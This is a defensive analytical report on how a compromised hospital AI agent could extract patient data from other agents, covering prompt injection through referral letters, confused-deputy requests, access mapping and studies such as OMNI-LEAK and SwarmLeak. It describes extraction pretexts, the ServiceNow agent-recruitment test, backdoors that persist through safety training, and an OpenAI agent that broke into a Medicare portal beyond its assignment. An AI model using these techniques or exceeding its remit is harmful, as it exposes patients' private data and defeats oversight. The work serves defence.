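# Compromised AI agents that query other AI systems for patient data: how the attack works and how to detect it

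## What the attack is and where the idea comes from

Hospitals have begun to give AI agents routine work such as booking appointments, sorting arrivals by urgency, summarising charts and answering patients' messages. In this report, an agent is a program built on a language model (software trained on text to produce text). It chooses its own steps and can call tools, read records or message other programs. If a hospital runs several agents, they can query one another. For instance, a scheduling agent may query a chart-summary agent to find out whether a patient booked for tomorrow needs an interpreter.

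An attacker takes control of one agent's behaviour while the agent's identity and permissions stay valid, and uses it to ask other agents for patient records. Each request travels through an approved channel under a name the recipient recognises, and may look like ordinary work. The agent that sends a request is the asking agent, and the one that receives it and holds or can retrieve the data is the answering agent. Only the asking agent needs to be compromised. *Emerging Risks of AI-to-AI Interactions in Health Care* (Athni, 2026) describes this scenario in a single sentence, without experimental evidence.

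### Agents, their connections and patient data

*A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent by the design of the whole system. A program counts as an agent if it works in several steps with earlier results shaping later ones, calls outside tools or databases as needed, keeps a memory of its task, or coordinates several roles with delegated responsibilities. The definition excludes a model that only answers one medical question. The attack depends on two of these properties, access to databases and delegation between roles.

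Agents commonly make these connections through two open protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) links an agent to tools and data. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). An AI application connects to a server, which offers it documents, prompt templates and tools, which are functions that the model can run. A hospital might put such a server in front of its appointment book or record system. The Model Context Protocol specification requires the application to get the user's consent before running a tool, but states that the protocol cannot enforce this. In the July 2026 version, the protocol handles each request independently and keeps no session, so any count of how many patients a client has asked about must be kept outside the protocol.

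Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for communication between AI agents. Google published it in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026, according to the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). An agent publishes a card, a small file that lists what the agent can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. Another agent reads the card and sends a message, which usually opens a task. The task passes through states such as working, completed or rejected, and the answering agent returns the finished result as an artifact. The protocol therefore allows the answering agent to refuse a task, but the hospital decides when it should.

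A2A is designed to keep agents opaque to each other, which matters a good deal for this attack. Ghumare explains that the calling agent cannot see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The answering agent cannot see the caller's either, and receives a message and some credentials. Authentication establishes which agent is asking, but neither the message nor the credentials show why it is asking or whether it is still working for the hospital.

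It is unclear how many hospitals use either protocol. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* describes growing use in businesses, but the foundation was describing a project it had adopted, and the number of supporting organisations is a poor guide to what hospitals use. The attack does not require A2A or MCP. A vendor's private message queue between two of its own products would work just as well.

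Patient data is health information that can be tied to a person. US law, mainly the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), calls it protected health information (PHI). It includes more than diagnoses and test results. CBS News' *Johns Hopkins Bayview warns patients of data breach* reported that a Baltimore hospital wrote to more than 3,100 patients in October 2026 about a spreadsheet that had gone astray. The exposed fields may have included names, admission dates, record numbers, departments and medications. The file held no Social Security numbers or financial account details. But a name next to the word "oncology" is already sensitive, and a scheduling agent routinely handles such pairs.

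### An invented hospital

Consider an invented hospital, all of whose figures are made up for illustration. It has 400,000 patients on file, and 120 of them have appointments today. Five agents work there:

- The scheduling agent books, moves and cancels appointments, and for that purpose reads referral letters and requests from outside.
- The triage agent sorts new cases by urgency.
- The chart-summary agent reads records and condenses them for staff and for the other agents.
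- The billing agent prepares claims.
- The patient-messaging agent drafts and sends replies to patients.

An attacker controls the scheduling agent. The other four work as their builders intended.

On an ordinary day the scheduling agent has an obvious reason to ask about the 120 patients with appointments, out of 400,000 on file, and about people who call to book or cancel. If the chart-summary agent answers any agent's questions about any patient, the attacker can ask about the other 399,880 too. The attacker can also ask for more than scheduling requires about a patient who does have an appointment that day, such as a full medication history when the scheduling agent only needs to know the patient's language to arrange an interpreter.

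### How an agent comes under an attacker's control

The best known route is prompt injection, in which a model reads text as data but obeys it as an instruction. A language model receives instructions and data in one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably separates them. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct injection, in which a user types the hostile instruction, from indirect injection, in which the instruction sits in a web page, an e-mail or another outside source that the model consults. The paper cites earlier experiments in which text planted in web pages and e-mails took over applications built on language models, and it notes that imported clinical notes or external documents could carry such text into a hospital's record system. Images can carry it too. In the invented hospital,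 an attacker could put the instruction in a referral letter, because the scheduling agent has to read referral letters and cannot choose who writes them.

An attacker can also compromise an agent through a tool's description. The agent decides when and how to use a tool partly by reading a short text written by the tool's supplier, so anyone who writes or alters that text can plant an instruction in it. Under the MCP specification, developers should treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Protection then depends on the list of trusted servers, which someone at the hospital has to maintain.

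Altered memory lasts longer than either. Many agents store notes from one task for use in the next, so a planted note continues to influence the agent after the document that carried it is gone. *PropGuard* (2026) proposes a defence for groups of agents in which an automated checker compares an agent's memory with its assigned task and looks for content that doesn't belong. This works well when an uncompromised memory would contain only the task. The checker has much more to sort through when a scheduling agent remembers the habits of forty clinics.

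An attacker with stolen credentials does not need to deceive any model, because an agent answering a request cannot distinguish a thief with a valid token from the token's owner. In early 2026 the security company Wiz examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found a misconfigured database that anyone could read and write to. The database held 1.5 million authentication tokens, and Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that an outsider could have used them to post and send messages as any agent on the platform. It also held private messages between agents, some of which contained credentials for unrelated services, including plaintext access keys for OpenAI's models.

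The last route is through a supplier. Goh and colleagues describe how an attacker can edit the parameters of an openly distributed model to add hidden behaviour that a trigger activates, without changing the model's benchmark scores. They cite research from Anthropic in which planted behaviour persisted through standard safety training. They have in mind a model that a hospital acquires before deployment, but every later update carries the same risk because it delivers new parameters or code into a system that already has its permissions. Updates also usually receive less scrutiny than the original purchase.

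An attacker who controls one agent still faces limits. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) describes these limits in a threat model that fits the hospital fairly well. The attacker can see which other agents exist, what they advertise, the current task and any results that reach the compromised agent, but cannot see the whole network, the inside of other agents or the messages between them. The compromised agent can send any message it likes, ignore a task or stall, but it cannot forge messages from other agents or tamper with them. The model also assumes that all healthy agents follow the protocol faithfully. This is the difficulty in the hospital, because a chart-summary agent that works as intended will summarise charts for whoever asks, including the compromised agent.

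### The proper channel and the wrong asker

Prompt injection is easily confused with this attack, but the defences against them differ. In an injection, the hostile text contains an instruction that the model should ignore. Goh and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a model to disregard its earlier instructions and then list all patients with HIV. A screening program can look for such wording, and a well-trained model may refuse.

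The compromised scheduling agent can send a request that looks routine, such as asking for a summary of one patient's chart before a visit. The chart-summary agent exists to answer such requests, so it does its normal job and gives the summary to an agent that should not have it. Computer security has an old term, "confused deputy", for a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who should not benefit from it.

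A small, well-formed request of this kind from a recognised agent passes all four layers of safeguards that Goh and colleagues recommend for hospitals. The first layer checks identity and the rate of requests, but the scheduling agent's identity is real, and an attacker can stay under a rate limit by working slowly. The second screens for known marks of injection, and the request has none. The third checks whether the action is within the model's permitted scope, and a chart-summary agent is allowed to read charts. The fourth requires a human to approve high-impact actions, but the examples given are changing a clinical record and starting a referral, not looking something up. These layers are sensible against the threats Goh and colleagues considered, and the rate limit would at least slow a bulk theft.

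There is some evidence that agents comply with requests from people they shouldn't. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which proposes a security design for health care agents, cites tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents retrieved 124 e-mail records, including sensitive personal information, for a requester who was not their owner but had framed the request suitably. The paper argues that the same pattern applied to a clinical database would be a reportable breach under HIPAA. This is an extrapolation from e-mail to patient records. A hospital's database can have row and column restrictions that those agents did not face, but the agents' willingness to help carries over.

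Some attacks mix these forms, and in practice mixed attacks may be the most common. An attacker may take over the scheduling agent through a prompt injection in a referral letter, then use it to ask plain questions. Or the compromised agent may add an injection to its own requests to take over the answering agent as well. *PropGuard* classifies an agent that has adopted a hostile message from a compromised neighbour separately from one with corrupted memory or tool output. Removing hostile instructions from the traffic between agents addresses injected requests but does not stop plain questions.

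### One sentence in an article about Moltbook

Athni's article appeared on 31 March 2026 in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, where Athni is a correspondent. It uses Moltbook to illustrate what might go wrong when medical AI systems talk to one another. Much of it concerns accidental errors. In its main example, one agent in an emergency department misreads an X-ray of a broken bone, and two others, which assign rooms and staff, act on the mistake.

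Athni's article describes this attack in a paragraph on privacy. The paragraph begins with accidents: agents that share patient data unintentionally, agents that look at records out of something like curiosity, and traces of patient data that linger in connected systems. It then turns to deliberate attacks and cites a reference each for model inversion and membership inference, two ways of extracting training data from a model. Next, Athni writes that individual agents may be compromised to "cleverly structure queries that steal patient data from co-located AI systems". Athni presents this as plausible but cites no reference for it, and the article reports no test of it.

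Athni also compares the technique to prompt injection, though native to the network of agents. The analogy fits how the first agent may be compromised, but it fits the theft less well because the second agent can behave correctly at every step.

The article's reports that Moltbook's agents hid their activities or withheld data are very weak evidence of how hospital agents would behave, because people may have written or prompted the posts. The site opened in January 2026 as a Reddit-style forum where agents post and reply, and Meta bought it in March. *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, noted at the time that doubts about the authenticity of the site's content had circulated from the first week. Wiz found about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, and no mechanism to tell an agent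 from a person with a script. Authorship was little clearer by October, when Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026) counted 2.92 million registered agents, of which the platform listed 7.3 per cent as verified and tied to a human. Athni acknowledges that critics attribute the most sensational threads to human prompting. The exposed tokens do show that a platform for agents can lose control of its agents' identities, whoever was writing the posts.

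A more useful idea in the article comes from the programmer Simon Willison, who calls it a "lethal trifecta" when one agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of sending data out. In the invented hospital, no single agent needs all three. The scheduling agent reads letters from strangers, the chart-summary agent holds the records, and the patient-messaging agent sends messages outside the hospital. A review that examined each agent separately might pass them all, but the messages between them would still combine the three capabilities.

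### How far hospitals have got, and whether it has happened

Figures for 2026 come from a survey of 250 US health-care leaders responsible for identity security or AI strategy. The research firm Vanson Bourne carried it out, and Imprivata, which sells access-management software, paid for it. According to TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval*, 28 per cent were using agentic AI, 44 per cent were running pilots or trials, and another 21 per cent expected to deploy it within a year. Seventy-two per cent reported that deployment "occasionally" happens without formal approval from the IT department. More relevant here, 37 per cent described their way of issuing identities and permissions to agents as ad hoc or unapproved.

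These numbers deserve some caution because Imprivata sells a remedy for the problem the survey describes. Respondents also estimated that agents play a part in about a third of workflows, yet only 28 per cent had deployed any, which suggests that they understood "agentic AI" loosely. Xu and colleagues reviewed more than 200 studies and concluded that research remains largely in benchmarks and controlled settings and that clinical adoption lags behind other fields. The survey and the review can both be right, because managers would count a billing tool as deployment even though it would hardly appear in a review of clinical research. Neither source gives the share of hospitals whose agents query one another, which would matter most here.

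Press coverage up to October 2026 includes no confirmed case of this attack in a hospital. In *Health care's emerging risk*, Bettelheim (2026) reports that experts think an outsider could use injected prompts to take over a physician's agent, look up sensitive information and move across clinical systems, but names no hospital where this has happened. Outside health care, researchers have shown agents enlisting other agents on ServiceNow, a business-software platform.

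Several real incidents resemble the attack but are not instances of it. In the Baltimore case, an employee uploaded the spreadsheet to a public AI tool that the hospital had not approved. In Ontario in 2024, as Bettelheim recounts, a transcription agent joined a meeting of hospital physicians through a recurring calendar invitation, recorded their discussion of seven patients and e-mailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation. Some of them no longer worked there. No attacker was involved. The software did its normal job but sent the result to the wrong people, which is also how an answering agent would fail.

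In the most serious case of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read non-public files. This happened in June, while the agent was on a routine assignment to find out what the Australian government spends on medicines. ICT&health's *AI-agenten hacken zorgsystemen om gegevens te vinden* relays the government's position that the portal has no link to claims or individual patient records and that the agent is not thought to have reached personal health information; the investigation was still open. OpenAI acknowledged that the agent had acted on its own outside the limits of its assignment, so this was not a case of an outsider steering a hospital's agent. OpenAI noticed the breach only in August, according to The Irish Times' *Could the Australian health service website hack happen in Ireland?* (2026), and its first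 warning went to a public mailbox on 10 September and took five more days to reach the government's cyber department. A compromised scheduling agent could be harder to notice because it would be using permissions that the hospital gave it, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none has occurred.

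## Mapping which agents can obtain patient data from which others

A hospital needs an access map to find dangerous combinations of agents. The map shows which patient data each agent can obtain, directly or by asking other agents. To draw it, the hospital lists every agent and records what each can read, which other agents it can discover and message, and under whose authority it answers requests. It then traces the chains of possible requests to find what data each agent can obtain through others.

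Messages between agents belong on the map as much as database permissions do. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), which formally models how agents exceed their permissions, counts a message to another agent as an action, just as it does a tool call.

### Finding the agents and what they can read

Most health organisations in the Imprivata survey said that agents sometimes go live without the IT department's approval, so the approved list is only a starting point for finding them. Unapproved agents leave traces in places such as invoices from model suppliers, access keys for the record system, and connections to the hospital's MCP servers. Updates may also have added agents to software the hospital already owns.

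Some agents launch sub-agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, warns that these sub-agents can keep running unseen after someone shuts down the agent that launched them. The list should show which agents can launch sub-agents and what stops the sub-agents.

The next entry is what each agent's account can open, which is often more than its job requires. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five international partners, gives the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. In another scenario, an agent that sorts customer tickets keeps relying on permissions it checked only at start-up. An attacker compromises a scheduling component, uses those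 permissions to reach account functions, and moves on to the agents for billing and refunds. This scenario closely resembles the one in the invented hospital.

An agent's stored notes also count as data it can read. A triage agent with notes on last week's patients can still repeat that information even if its login no longer gives it access to their records. If several agents share one service account, the map has to show each of them with all of that account's access, because the record system cannot distinguish between them.

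### Which agents can find and message each other

This part of the map should come from the configuration, because an attacker can use a connection that no legitimate task has ever used, and traffic alone would not show it. Reid and colleagues also recommend a graph of how information actually flows between agents. Comparing that graph with the configuration reveals unused links, which are the easiest to remove.

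Default settings can create many connections between agents. The security company AppOmni demonstrated this on Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI feature, and The Hacker News reported the results in November 2025. Three defaults together let agents recruit one another. Both language models that a customer could select supported discovery, agents published to the same channel automatically joined the same team, and the platform marked every newly published agent as discoverable. When an agent could not finish a task, a background component called the Orchestrator searched the team for another agent suited to it.

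Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's chief of security research, put two of ServiceNow's stock agents on a channel that only an administrator could use. One agent read and categorised support tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. Costello also created a user who could file tickets but not read other people's, and filed a ticket as that user. Its description contained an instruction to copy in the text of a ticket that the user could not open, with the help of other agents if necessary. When the administrator set the first agent to work on the planted ticket, the agents fetched the protected text and wrote it into the planted ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In further tests, Costello got agents to grant a malicious user the administrator role and to e-mail the contents of records to an outsider.

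ServiceNow replied that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation to make the risk clearer. AppOmni's account of the test also advertises AgentGuard, a monitoring product it sells for this problem. Still, ServiceNow confirmed what the agents did, and most of the remedies are settings that customers already have. They can use supervised mode for any tool that changes records or sends e-mail, so that a person reviews each action first. One override, off by default, makes all of an agent's tools run unsupervised if any one of them does, and customers can leave it off. They can also split agents into teams, each with only the agents that one task needs.

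The team setting matters most for an access map. If a hospital published its five agents to one such channel, each could message the other four. The map would then have 20 one-way links, without anyone having decided that any of them were necessary.

### Whose authority the answering agent uses

In AppOmni's test, the agents were confused deputies because they used the permissions of the administrator who had started the session to act on an instruction from a user with almost no permissions.

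The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper about an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. A compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could save usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote the billing records. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own permission and the user's request, and no way to specify which one it was using for each file.

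As Reid and colleagues point out, developers generally do not train language models to question the authority behind an instruction, so an agent tends to treat a request from another agent as authorized.

The map should therefore record, for every answering agent, whose permissions apply when it looks something up for another. An agent's permissions can be much broader than those of the person using it. Okta, which sells identity management, tested an assistant for questions about pay in *An AI agent is not a service app*. When the assistant ran as an ordinary service application, it had permission to read every salary in the company and change anyone's, though the employee using it could do neither. Once Okta gave the agent its own identity, a request that had previously worked for the same employee failed.

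With these four entries for each agent, a reader can trace the chains of requests between agents. Suppose the invented hospital has barred its scheduling agent from opening charts and from messaging the chart-summary agent. The scheduling agent can still ask the triage agent how soon a new patient needs a slot, and the triage agent can ask the chart-summary agent about that patient's history. If the scheduling agent is compromised, it can ask the triage agent for the history instead, and the triage agent will get it from the chart-summary agent and send it back.

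The number of charts this exposes depends on which permissions apply when the queried agent responds. In this invented example, the scheduling agent is allowed to ask for facts about the 120 patients with appointments today. The triage agent is allowed to see the charts of 900 patients with open cases, 30 of whom also have appointments today.

| Permissions that the chart-summary agent applies | Charts the scheduling agent can reach (invented figures) |
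|---|---|
| Its own account | 400,000 |
| Those of the agent that asked it, triage | 900 |
| Those of the original asker, scheduling | 120 |
| Only those that every agent in the chain holds | 30 |

Let C be the set of charts that the chart-summary agent can open, T the set that triage may see, and S the set that scheduling may ask about. The rows are then C, C ∩ T, C ∩ S and C ∩ T ∩ S. Applying another agent's permissions can shrink the set but never enlarge it. If the request runs under the answering agent's own account, adding agents to the chain does not shrink the set.

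*CAPMAS* (2026), a proposed architecture for delegating permissions between agents, uses the rule in the last row. This rule gives an attacker the least data, but it would also block legitimate questions about 90 of today's 120 patients. The hospital could avoid this by letting triage see more data, although anyone who compromised triage would then get more too.

The figure of 120 assumes that the chart-summary agent can identify the original asker. If it sees only its immediate caller's credentials, the figure is 900. The original asker's identity has to travel with the request in a form that intermediate agents cannot alter. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an analysis of identity and permissions in groups of agents, requires that the authority at every hop trace back cryptographically to a grant by a human. A scheduling agent that works through referral letters overnight has no human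 asker, so it would need a standing grant, with written limits, from whoever put it into service. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds several proposals that agree on preserving the delegation chain and narrowing permissions at each hop, but it treats this as a design intuition shared by a few early sources. Because there is no settled standard, a hospital should ask its vendors which rule their agents follow.

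The same rule has to hold at every answering agent. If the triage agent answers under its own account, the scheduling agent can still obtain its notes on 900 open cases, even when it cannot obtain the charts. An agent may also retain what it looked up for one asker and repeat it to another. Reid and colleagues call this context leakage, and cite an experiment in which agents that summarised meetings for several parties leaked private information roughly 40 per cent of the time, despite explicit instructions about privacy. An agent that serves several askers needs a separate working memory for each. Otherwise, the map must show that all of them can obtain whatever the agent has recently read.

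### When the original asker has wide permissions

Answering queries with only the asker's permissions limits what a compromised agent can obtain if it has few permissions of its own. This gives much less protection when hostile text reaches an agent working for someone who has many permissions. Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a small system to measure this in *OMNI-LEAK*.

The system had an orchestrator agent that divided each user's request into parts and handed them to two specialised agents. One turned questions into database queries, and the other wrote and sent e-mails. The database held a public table about employees and a private table with their Social Security numbers. If a user lacked the necessary privilege, the database agent could not open the private table or detect that it existed, so an attacker without that privilege could not get the numbers by asking the system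 directly.

The attacker instead placed an instruction in the department-name field of the public table. When a privileged user asked an ordinary question, such as which department a colleague worked in, the database agent read the instruction and fetched the Social Security numbers. It passed them to the orchestrator with a request to forward them, and the orchestrator had the notification agent email them to the attacker. Access control did not stop the leak because the privileged user was authorized to see every record the database agent opened.

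Naik and colleagues tested five models from 2025, with 3,000 runs each. When the attacker did not know the database's layout, the attack succeeded about once in 7 to 13 queries with GPT-4.1 mini, once in 14 to 20 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and once in 34 to 56 with GPT-4.1. It never succeeded with o4-mini or Claude Sonnet 4, although o4-mini leaked data about once in 500 queries on the smallest database when the attacker knew the layout. Claude Sonnet 4 withstood only the e-mail version of the attack. It complied about once in 10 queries when the planted text asked it to put the numbers into the public table instead and the attacker knew the layout. The researchers suspect that its training against phishing made it resist e-mail requests in particular.

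A preliminary trial also tested the database agent alone, using an invented patient database with diagnoses and insurance numbers. Claude Sonnet 4 leaked data about once in 7 queries, and GPT-4.1 mini once in 10 to 20. The attacks were unrefined, but the attacker knew the database's layout.

These rates are a poor forecast for a hospital because all five test questions in the main experiment were about department names, where the text had been planted, whereas few questions in a hospital would involve any one referral letter. But staff ask many questions, so even a low rate could still matter. Naik and colleagues calculate that a rate of one in 500 could expose a company of 100 people within five days, which implies that each person asks one question a day.

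The paper's experiment with mixed models is the most relevant to this map. With Claude Sonnet 4 as orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini as the agents below it, the attack succeeded once in every 6 to 16 queries. With the positions reversed, it succeeded at most once in 84 queries, and under some conditions never. In the first arrangement, GPT-4.1 mini paraphrased the planted instruction before passing it up, so no sign of it reached Claude Sonnet 4, the more resistant model. A hospital therefore cannot rely on a resistant orchestrator to protect it from a weaker agent that reads text from outside.

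The map therefore needs to mark the agents that read outsiders' text, the agents that can send data out, and the staff whose requests may pass through both. In the invented hospital, a consultant with access to every chart might ask the chart-summary agent about a patient whose file includes an imported letter. If the letter contains an instruction, the session can access every chart the consultant can, and the figure of 120 in the table no longer applies.

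### Network shape and distance

An access map also shows how many steps separate each agent from the records. *Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this distance affects leakage. The researchers gave one agent in a group a synthetic document with private details, and gave the others a task description without them. An attacking agent then asked for information as if the shared task required it. In each of up to ten rounds, every agent saw the latest responses of the agents it was linked to. The researchers then calculated the share of private details that the attacker had obtained.

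They arranged four, five or six agents in six shapes. The results for six agents with two of the four models tested were:

| Shape | Links | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Every agent to every other | 25.3% | 4.5% |
| Star with ring | A central agent to all, and each outer agent to its neighbours | 23.6% | 2.6% |
| Star | A central agent to all | 23.2% | 2.2% |
| Circle | Each agent to two neighbours | 17.0% | 3.3% |
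| Tree | Each agent to those directly above and below | 15.1% | 2.4% |
| Chain | A single line | 13.0% | 2.2% |

With Llama, the complete network leaked about twice as much as the chain. With GPT-4o, the differences between network shapes were about as large as the variation between repeated runs, so the ranking means little. The model affected leakage more than the network shape did.

Distance had a clearer effect. In a chain of six agents running Llama, with the document held by the agent at one end, an attacker next to that agent recovered 21.8 per cent of the details. The share fell to 13.5 per cent at two steps, 6.4 at three, 3.5 at four and 1.3 at five. In the star, an outer agent recovered 30.8 per cent from the central agent but only 12.8 per cent from another outer agent. Adding links between neighbouring outer agents raised recovery from another outer agent to 25.3 per cent, though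 results varied widely between runs. If every agent in a hospital consults the chart-summary agent, the network is a star with the records at its centre, which is the most exposed position in a star.

Most of the leakage happened within the first three or four rounds, so a limit on conversation length would have to be very tight to help. Dates, times and places leaked most, names much less, and regulated identifiers such as Social Security numbers almost never. This is only partly reassuring in a hospital, where the time and place of a chemotherapy session can reveal a diagnosis.

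Liu and colleagues recommend sparse or hierarchical networks, more distance between likely attackers and sensitive data, and few shortcuts. But their agents were discussing a common task, and details could be lost each time an agent restated what it had heard. A triage agent that forwards a chart summary word for word loses no details, so two steps of separation may protect a hospital less than these figures suggest. The rule about authority deserves more weight than distance because it limits what an attacker can get, no matter how often it asks.

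### Which links to cut and what each cut costs

Unused links and automatic discovery should be removed first, because no current task depends on them. Without them, a task that an agent cannot finish will fail or go to a person, and someone must approve and configure each new connection. Clinics that often change their procedures will notice the delay.

In the invented hospital, the next link to consider changing is the one from scheduling to triage, because the scheduling agent reads letters from strangers. The hospital could reverse the flow by having the triage agent write an urgency code into the appointment book, where the scheduling agent can read it but can't ask the triage agent anything. This closes the path to the charts. But a clerk or nurse then has to answer follow-up questions, such as whether a patient can wait until Thursday when Tuesday is full. The code also goes out of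 date if the patient gets worse and the triage agent doesn't update it.

Cutting the link from triage to chart summary would do more harm. Without it, the triage agent may not find out that a patient with a head injury takes blood thinners, and may put that patient too far down the queue. It makes more sense to keep the link but limit triage's authority to the charts of its 900 open cases. The hospital then has to add new arrivals to the list of open cases within moments and allow an exception for emergencies. A compromised triage agent could also use the exception, so staff should review each use.

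The patient-messaging agent can send data out of the hospital. In supervised mode, staff would have to approve each reply before the agent sends it, which could stop a stolen record from getting out but would take staff time. Reid and colleagues warn that people who get repeated approval requests tire and start approving by reflex. Requiring approval only for messages that contain chart data would reduce the number of requests. Appointment reminders could go out unsupervised if the agent fills them from a fixed template.

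There is some evidence from outside medicine on how restrictions affect agents' legitimate work. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) tests a system that tracks delegated authority from one agent to the next and checks each request against what has already happened in the session. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, the rate of successful data theft fell from between 75 and 100 per cent to zero in all four domains. Utility, the measure of how well agents still did their legitimate work, fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other. The checks took well under a millisecond. None of the tasks was clinical, and the system's designer carried out the evaluation. If a hospital saw a similar drop in utility, staff would have to take over about one task in ten, and the map would need to show whether those tasks were reminders or urgent referrals.

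The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad access to sensitive data. Taken literally, this advice would mean cutting every link to the charts, which would disable the chart-summary agent and remove most of the triage agent's usefulness. A hospital that keeps such a link accepts more risk than the agencies recommend, and should be able to name the clinical task it serves and who approved it.

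## How ordinary-looking queries extract patient data

When the access map shows a path to patient data, the attacker still has to extract it by asking questions that other agents will answer. The attacker can do this in six main ways, and researchers have tested only some of them between agents.

| Mechanism | What the attacker gains | Where researchers have shown it |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for more than the task needs | Extra fields about a patient | Between agents |
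| Giving a false reason | Fields that a policy withholds | Between agents |
| Assembling small answers | Facts that no single answer contains | Between agents, and from a user to one agent |
| Subtracting counts | One fact about one patient | In statistical databases |
| Drawing on an agent's memory | Earlier patients' cases | From a user or a tool to one agent |
| Inferring training data | Whether a model learned from a person's data, or a trait of that person | In genomic databases and stand-alone models |

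### Asking for more than the task needs

The simplest method is to request more data than a real task needs from an agent that decides for itself how much to include. For example, a compromised scheduling agent might ask for a summary of a patient's whole chart when it books an interpreter. The request names the right patient and comes at a plausible time, so only the fields in the reply look wrong, and a reviewer would have to know what scheduling requires to notice them.

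The attacking agent in Liu and colleagues' network experiments used this method, but agents also overshare when nobody is trying to make them. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models talk through everyday tasks, such as consulting a psychiatrist or negotiating with a landlord. Each model held the profile of an invented person, with 147 personal attributes on average. GPT-5 labeled which attributes were appropriate to share for each task.

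Models that shared more of the information a task required also shared more inappropriate information. Qwen3 4B Instruct shared about 46 per cent of the necessary attributes and 4.7 per cent of the inappropriate ones, while Llama 3.1 8B shared about 25 per cent and 0.8 per cent. Leakage rose by up to three times when conversations went from one turn to six. Some increase is expected because the measure counts every disclosure in a conversation, and longer conversations have more messages. An attacker can still exploit the increase by asking follow-up questions. All seven models were open-weight, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to the larger commercial models a hospital might buy.

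An answering agent may also retrieve more than it discloses, fetching records for itself without passing on all their content. If it retrieves patient identifiers and leaves no trace of them in its final answer, the result is silent access. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, measured this in 374,000 trials with five models and 100 synthetic patient records. In the records they planted canary values, which are unique invented values whose appearance in an answer proves a leak. They then set clinical tasks that the models could complete without knowing who the patient was.

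Three of the models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3.6-Plus) fetched identifiers anyway, in 11 to 38 per cent of trials. GPT-5.5 did so only under the two loosest of four privacy policies, and Claude Opus 4.8 never did. Under the strictest policy, 48 to 93 per cent of the three models' unnecessary look-ups left no canary value in the answer. The unnecessary look-ups did not clearly make the answers more complete.

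A hospital that reviews only agents' replies would therefore miss much of this activity. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) cites a separate benchmark, AgentLeak, in which checking only the final output missed 41.7 per cent of privacy violations. The record system's access log is a better place to look if it shows which agent opened each record and for which task.

The attacker gains nothing yet when the answering agent accesses patient identifiers without revealing them. But the identifiers are now in the agent's working memory, and a later question can get the agent to reveal them.

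### Giving a false but plausible reason

If a policy requires the answering agent to withhold a field, the attacker can offer a reason to make an exception. This takes some knowledge of how the hospital works, which a compromised scheduling agent already has from its own messages and notes.

Farajidizaji, Raina and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmLeak*, tested such reasons between agents. They placed a victim agent in a group chat with one or four attacking agents that posed as colleagues. The victim could look up a record with five protected fields, such as a name, a date of birth and a medical record number, but its instructions prohibited posting any of them in the chat. The attackers used seven kinds of pretext:

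- **Urgency:** a task is stuck, and the missing field would get it moving.
- **Routine handoff:** the next colleague needs the field to take over the case.
- **Verification:** the field would complete a check, such as whether a referral matches the right patient.
- **Reciprocity:** the attacker shares details from its own case first and invites the victim to do the same.
- **Task dependency:** the field is an input to some step in solving a problem.
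- **Steered recommendation:** the attacker asks for advice and guides the victim towards suggesting disclosure.
- **Consistency trap:** the attacker obtains general advice, then uses it to argue that the victim should disclose the field.

The last two are harder to screen for because the conversation can open with a request for advice rather than data. Steering was the most successful pretext when a single attacker faced GPT-OSS 120B. The model leaked at least one field in 20 of 24 runs, compared with 11 to 15 for each of the other pretexts. This lead disappeared when four attackers worked together, so the ranking is uncertain. The victim model mattered far more than the pretext, since two models leaked in nearly every run under every pretext and one never leaked.

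Four attackers did no better overall than one with the same budget of text to read and write, so a single compromised agent is enough for a hospital to worry about. Persistence can also work. In one run, the model Nemotron 3.5 Lightning retrieved the protected record, withheld it in two replies and posted all five fields in the third.

Attackers in the experiment could not invent emergencies or claim authority beyond their roles. Lee and colleagues tested a false claim of authority, though their requester was a user and they measured retrieval. When the user falsely claimed that someone had approved the workflow, the three susceptible models fetched unnecessary identifiers 3.6 to 34.6 times as often as after a plain request. Under the three stricter policies, the false claim led to a look-up in 43 to 76 per cent of trials, compared with 0.3 to 1.3 per cent for the plain request.

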